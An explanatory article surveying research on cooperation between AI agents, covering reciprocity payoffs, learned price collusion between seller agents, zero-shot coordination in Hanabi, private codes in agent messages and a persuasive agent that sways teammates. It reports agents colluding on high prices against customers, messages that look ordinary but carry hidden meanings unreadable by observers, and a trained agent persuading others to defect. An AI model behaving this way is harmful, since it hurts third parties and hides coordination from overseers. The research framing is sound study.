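The objection is weaker for agents that reciprocate. Suppose people choose between a greedy agent and one that cooperates first and then copies its partner. The agents play ten rounds, and their messages are honest. The table shows the average total for the person choosing.

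| | Partner reciprocates | Partner is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Own agent reciprocates** | 500 | 272.5 |
| **Own agent is greedy** | 300 | 275 |

The reciprocating agent gains 200 when it meets another like it and loses 2.5 when it meets a greedy one. A selfish user should therefore choose it if more than about 1.2% of partners reciprocate. Reciprocating becomes less attractive if a greedy agent lies in the first round or if the agents meet only once.

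Advantage Alignment requires the partner's advantages during training, but not afterwards. Two companies might not want to share that information, but each could train its agent against simulated partners with made-up goals and then deploy it with real partners. This would work only if the simulated goals resembled the real ones. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) points to an older reciprocity method by Lerer and Peysakhovich, which learns one cooperative and one defecting behaviour and switches between them depending on what the partner does.

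### When cooperation harms people outside the game

All these methods count only the payoffs of the agents in the game. Suppose two sellers' agents each set a price of 8 or 10 for a product that costs 5 to make. The 100 customers buy from the cheaper seller, or split equally between the two if the prices match.

| | Seller 2 charges 10 | Seller 2 charges 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller 1 charges 10** | 250, 250 | 0, 300 |
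| **Seller 1 charges 8** | 300, 0 | 150, 150 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means keeping prices high. If both sellers cooperate, they earn 200 more in total, and their customers pay 200 more. Ordinary joint training would tend to push the agents towards the lower price, which customers would prefer. Advantage Alignment could teach each agent to punish a rival's price cut, and the penalty Tennant and colleagues used would discourage an agent from undercutting a rival that had kept its price high.

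Duque and colleagues cite a 2023 paper proving that a simple kind of learning agent can reach cooperation in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. The paper's title describes this as collusion. The proof covers the abstract game, not a real market, but the incentives are the same as in the pricing example.

Including customers in the total reward wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. If the same 100 people buy at either price, the sellers' gain from charging 10 instead of 8 equals the customers' loss, so the total reward is the same at both prices. To keep the price at 8, the developer would have to give the customers' losses extra weight or forbid the agents from coordinating on prices.

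## Does learned cooperation carry over to unfamiliar partners?

Most of the jointly trained agents described so far worked with their training partners. Once deployed, an agent may also meet people, or agents that another company trained. Jointly trained agents can do very badly with unfamiliar partners, even when everyone wants the same outcome, because they have learned signals that only their training partners understand. Researchers have largely fixed this problem in one card game by changing how the agents train. For language models, there is less evidence, and the results are more mixed.

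### A convention that nobody else knows

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game of ten levers. Two agents each choose a lever without communicating, and they receive a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other.

Two agents that train together settle on one of the nine better levers, say the fourth, and earn 1.0 every time. Another pair, trained separately, might settle on the seventh. When agents from separate runs meet, they choose the same lever about one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. If both had chosen the distinct lever, they would have earned 0.9 every time. Ordinary joint training doesn't teach agents to choose it, because partners who can settle on a lever together earn more from one that pays 1.0.

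These agents fail with new partners on a familiar task, which is different from failing on a new task. MAPoRL's debaters and the models trained with CoSIR improved on tasks they hadn't trained on, but that doesn't show that they could work with partners they hadn't trained with. Working with people is a further test, since people haven't been through any version of the agents' training.

The standard test of cooperation with new partners is cross-play. Researchers train several teams separately with the same method, then swap their members. If the mixed teams score much lower than the original ones, the agents have probably learned private conventions. The test is easy to run, but it is lenient because all the agents learned by the same method.

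### Shuffling the labels

Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, stops agents from relying on arbitrary labels. Before each training game, the software shuffles the names of interchangeable things, separately for each agent. An agent that always pulls "lever 4" then finds that its partner's "lever 4" is usually a different lever, so it earns 0.11 on average. No other lever pays 0.9, so the shuffling never moves that one, and choosing it still earns 0.9. Reinforcement learning therefore teaches both agents to choose it. In symbols, other-play maximises the average of

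J(π₁, φ(π₂)), over all relabellings φ that leave the game unchanged

where J is the team's expected reward and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy with its labels shuffled.

The researchers also tested other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players use a limited supply of hints to tell each other about colours and numbers, and the team earns up to 25 points by playing cards in the right order. The colours are interchangeable, so other-play shuffles them. The table shows average scores for small neural networks, with 12 agents per method.

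| Training method | With training partner | With agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard joint training | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With practice at judging its own cards | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores with training partners are almost identical, so you can't predict the failure in the first row from them. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted at a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card". Training agents to predict whether a card was playable helped more than other-play did alone, perhaps because it encouraged them to act on a hint's literal meaning.

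Other-play works only if the designer knows which labels are interchangeable. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, note that finding these labels is computationally hard, though *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn them. Cui and colleagues instead train a series of agents, each of which learns the best reply to the one before it. This gives two agents less opportunity to invent a code together. Hu and colleagues had tried a similar approach in Hanabi without success, but Cui and colleagues got competitive results by training all the agents in the series at once.

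### Describing the game in words

Another remedy is to describe the game in ordinary language. Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, built R3D2, an agent that uses a very small language model to read the state of the game and each possible move as text. It trained only by playing with copies of itself. In two-player games, R3D2 agents from separate training runs scored about as well together as they did with their own training partners. With three to five players, they scored above 15. Agents trained on the usual numerical encoding did well with familiar partners but poorly with unfamiliar ones.

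Sudhakar and colleagues suggest that text makes it easier to see which situations are equivalent, since swapping red for blue changes only a few words. But reading the game as text wasn't enough on its own, since a version that did so but picked its moves from a fixed numbered list did worse with unfamiliar partners. The researchers tested R3D2 with new partners, including agents trained by other methods, and with new numbers of players, but not with people.

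General-purpose language models can play Hanabi without special training. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 of them, and the best averaged about 15 to 18 points. When different models played together, they scored between what the weaker and the stronger model scored with copies of themselves. This is a much better result with unfamiliar partners than the fall from 24 to 2.5, but the models scored far lower than specialised agents do with familiar partners.

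Ramesh and colleagues also fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Hanabi moves that another model had rated. Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning improved its performance by 11 percentage points on another cooperative game, where a group guesses numbers or words without a central organiser. This is evidence that the training carries over to a new task, but not that it carries over to new partners.

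### Working with people

Cross-play scores can be a poor guide to how well agents play with people. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to play Hanabi with two agents. The first, from standard joint training, had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, but it averaged 9.15 with people. The second, trained with other-play and practice at judging its own cards, averaged 15.75. It did better than the first in 15 of the 20 matched comparisons and tied in two. People still lost all their lives in 45% of games with the second agent, compared with 85% with the first.

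Varied training partners can help too, as the experiments with fictitious co-play showed. Several newer studies tested agents with people:

- *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that training with varied, imperfect partners helped agents work with 40 people in Overcooked. They generally still scored lower with people than with other AI agents.
- *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) tested an agent that infers its partner's strategy. In a study with 119 people, its teams scored higher than those of two other agents.
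- *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) tested an agent that predicts what its partner intends to do. Of 66 participants, 48 preferred it to two alternatives.

The benefit of training with varied partners depends on how much those partners differ from the ones an agent will meet later. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), agents trained with fictitious co-play did worse when the researchers changed the method for generating test partners. *CollabBench*, which trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, used different simulated personalities for training and testing in one of its environments. But the researchers made the training personalities by slightly altering the test ones, so the test partners were still fairly familiar.

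### Does human language prevent private codes?

Shared meanings sometimes help language models coordinate with unfamiliar partners, because the models communicate in words that other models and people already understand. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) included a small game in which one player had to signal card 1 or card 2 by choosing action A or C. Leading models wrote programs to play it, and nearly all of the programs matched A with 1 and C with 2, although the opposite convention would have worked equally well.

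In another of their games, the models did much worse. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The team gains 10 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with a light for free, or pay 5 to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. Removing the wall guarantees a total of 5. If Bob reads the light correctly with probability p and always guesses, signalling earns more only when

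10p − 10(1 − p) > 5, or p > 0.75

Nothing about a light suggests a cat more than a dog, so strangers should remove the wall. Gemini 3 Pro instead used the light to mean "cat". Copies of Gemini interpreted it the same way, but GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog". In its reasoning, each model treated its own choice as the natural one. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall.

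GPT-5.2 did worse when it was told that its partner was an identical copy. It removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. The rest of the time, it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob couldn't tell from the light which animal it had seen.

Adding a written rule against relying on arbitrary conventions to every agent's prompt led the models to remove the wall consistently. But the rule made them too cautious in repeated games, where they could have worked out a convention as they played. This approach also requires developers to agree on the rule in advance.

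These models hadn't trained together on the game, and joint training could make private meanings more common. If the reward depends only on the team's result, a message that only the partner understands is rewarded as much as a clear one. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites an experiment by Lee, Cho and Kiela in which agents first learned to communicate in human language and then trained on a reward that had nothing to do with language. The agents still found each other's messages useful, but the messages drifted from ordinary usage unless the researchers added constraints on grammar and meaning.

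A message can also look ordinary and still have a private meaning. The colour hint in Hanabi was a true, readable statement about the partner's cards, but it worked as an instruction to discard one. Reading the agents' messages wouldn't necessarily reveal a code like this.

*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) tested whether signals that small agents developed during training were useful with unfamiliar partners. Messages raised the success score by 0.288 when the agents had trained together, but by an average of only 0.001 across 90 pairings of agents from different runs. These agents didn't start with a human language, so the result shows that joint training can produce a private code, but not that language models will develop one.

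RLHF penalizes a language model for drifting from its starting policy, which should discourage it from inventing a code. MAGRPO leaves this penalty out. Developers could also check that agents use words in the same way. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes testing agents on shared examples and allowing them to rely only on terms they apply alike. This reduced disagreement between fine-tuned language models by 51%.

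A more direct test would be to train several teams of language models separately and then swap their members. Zeng and colleagues trained each version of their teams only once, as did Mao and Perrault, so neither study had a second team of the same kind to swap with.

### One persuasive agent among untrained teammates

An agent could try to persuade strangers to cooperate instead of adapting to them. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) call this alignment propagation in *You Only Align Once*, and tested it in a prisoner's dilemma between two teams of five. In each round, each team's members speak in turn and then vote on whether to cooperate. Each team gains 3 points if both cooperate and loses 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gains 6 and the other loses 6. Three of the ten rounds multiply these points by 3, 5 and 10 respectively.

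The persuasive agent learned by imitation, not through joint training. The researchers had a larger model, Kimi-K2, play 10,000 games and kept the examples in which it chose to cooperate and argued for the common good. They then trained Qwen3-14B on these examples and placed it with four copies of the model that hadn't received this training. The table shows how often teams cooperated, depending on their fifth member.

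| Fifth member of the team | Rounds with cooperation |
|---|---|
| Another untrained agent | 24.8% |
| An agent trained on general reasoning examples | 41% |
| The persuasive agent, limited to stating its vote | 38% |
| The persuasive agent, free to argue | 62.2% |

Some of the increase comes from having one reliable vote for cooperation. If each untrained agent voted to cooperate 36% of the time, independently of the others, a team of five would cooperate in about 25% of rounds. Replacing one member with an agent that always votes to cooperate would raise this to 45%, even if it persuaded no one. The vote alone could therefore account for the muted agent's 38%, while the arguments added another 24 points.

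This suggests that persuasion matters more than simple conformity, since a bare recommendation had so little effect. But the teammates may have been following whoever spoke at length and with confidence, rather than weighing the arguments carefully. Giving the agent equally long but weak arguments would help separate these explanations.

There is less evidence that the teammates learned anything lasting, and their weights didn't change. When Hsing and colleagues replaced the persuasive agent after cooperation had become stable, the cooperation rate fell from 92.6% to 64.3%, still well above the usual 24.8%. But the remaining agents could see the results of earlier rounds, which may have encouraged them to keep cooperating. The researchers acknowledge that a cleaner test would start a new game with agents that had previously met the persuasive one.

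The effect also varied with the story used to present the game. In a smaller test, adding one persuasive agent raised cooperation from 38% to 80% when the teams were allocating processors, but only from 32% to 36% when they were setting trade policy. Adding a persuasive agent also worked with other models. In teams of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, cooperation rose from about 65% to 92%.

The paper's most striking result on a new task comes from Sugarscape, a simulation in which 100 agents trade to survive. When every agent had the new training, 91.5% of trades succeeded, compared with 21.6% when none did, though this comparison doesn't test persuasion. Trades between untrained agents succeeded 34.8% of the time with no trained agents present and 38.2% when half the population was trained. Persuasion spread much less easily when agents met in pairs than when one agent could address the whole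 team.

### When the persuasive agent has a bad aim

The same method can spread defection. When Hsing and colleagues trained another agent on arguments for defecting and placed it in a team of Llama agents, cooperation fell from 62% to 13%. The untrained agents could be persuaded to cooperate or to defect, so one hostile agent can damage such a team.

A cooperative agent can give bad advice if the other team is hostile. Counting the extra weight on some rounds, a team that always cooperates against one that always defects loses 150 points over the game, but it would lose only 75 by always defecting. The researchers removed arguments for retaliation from the training examples, so the agent had no examples of when to stop cooperating. Greedy partners may therefore be able to exploit it easily, as they could agents trained on the total payoff.
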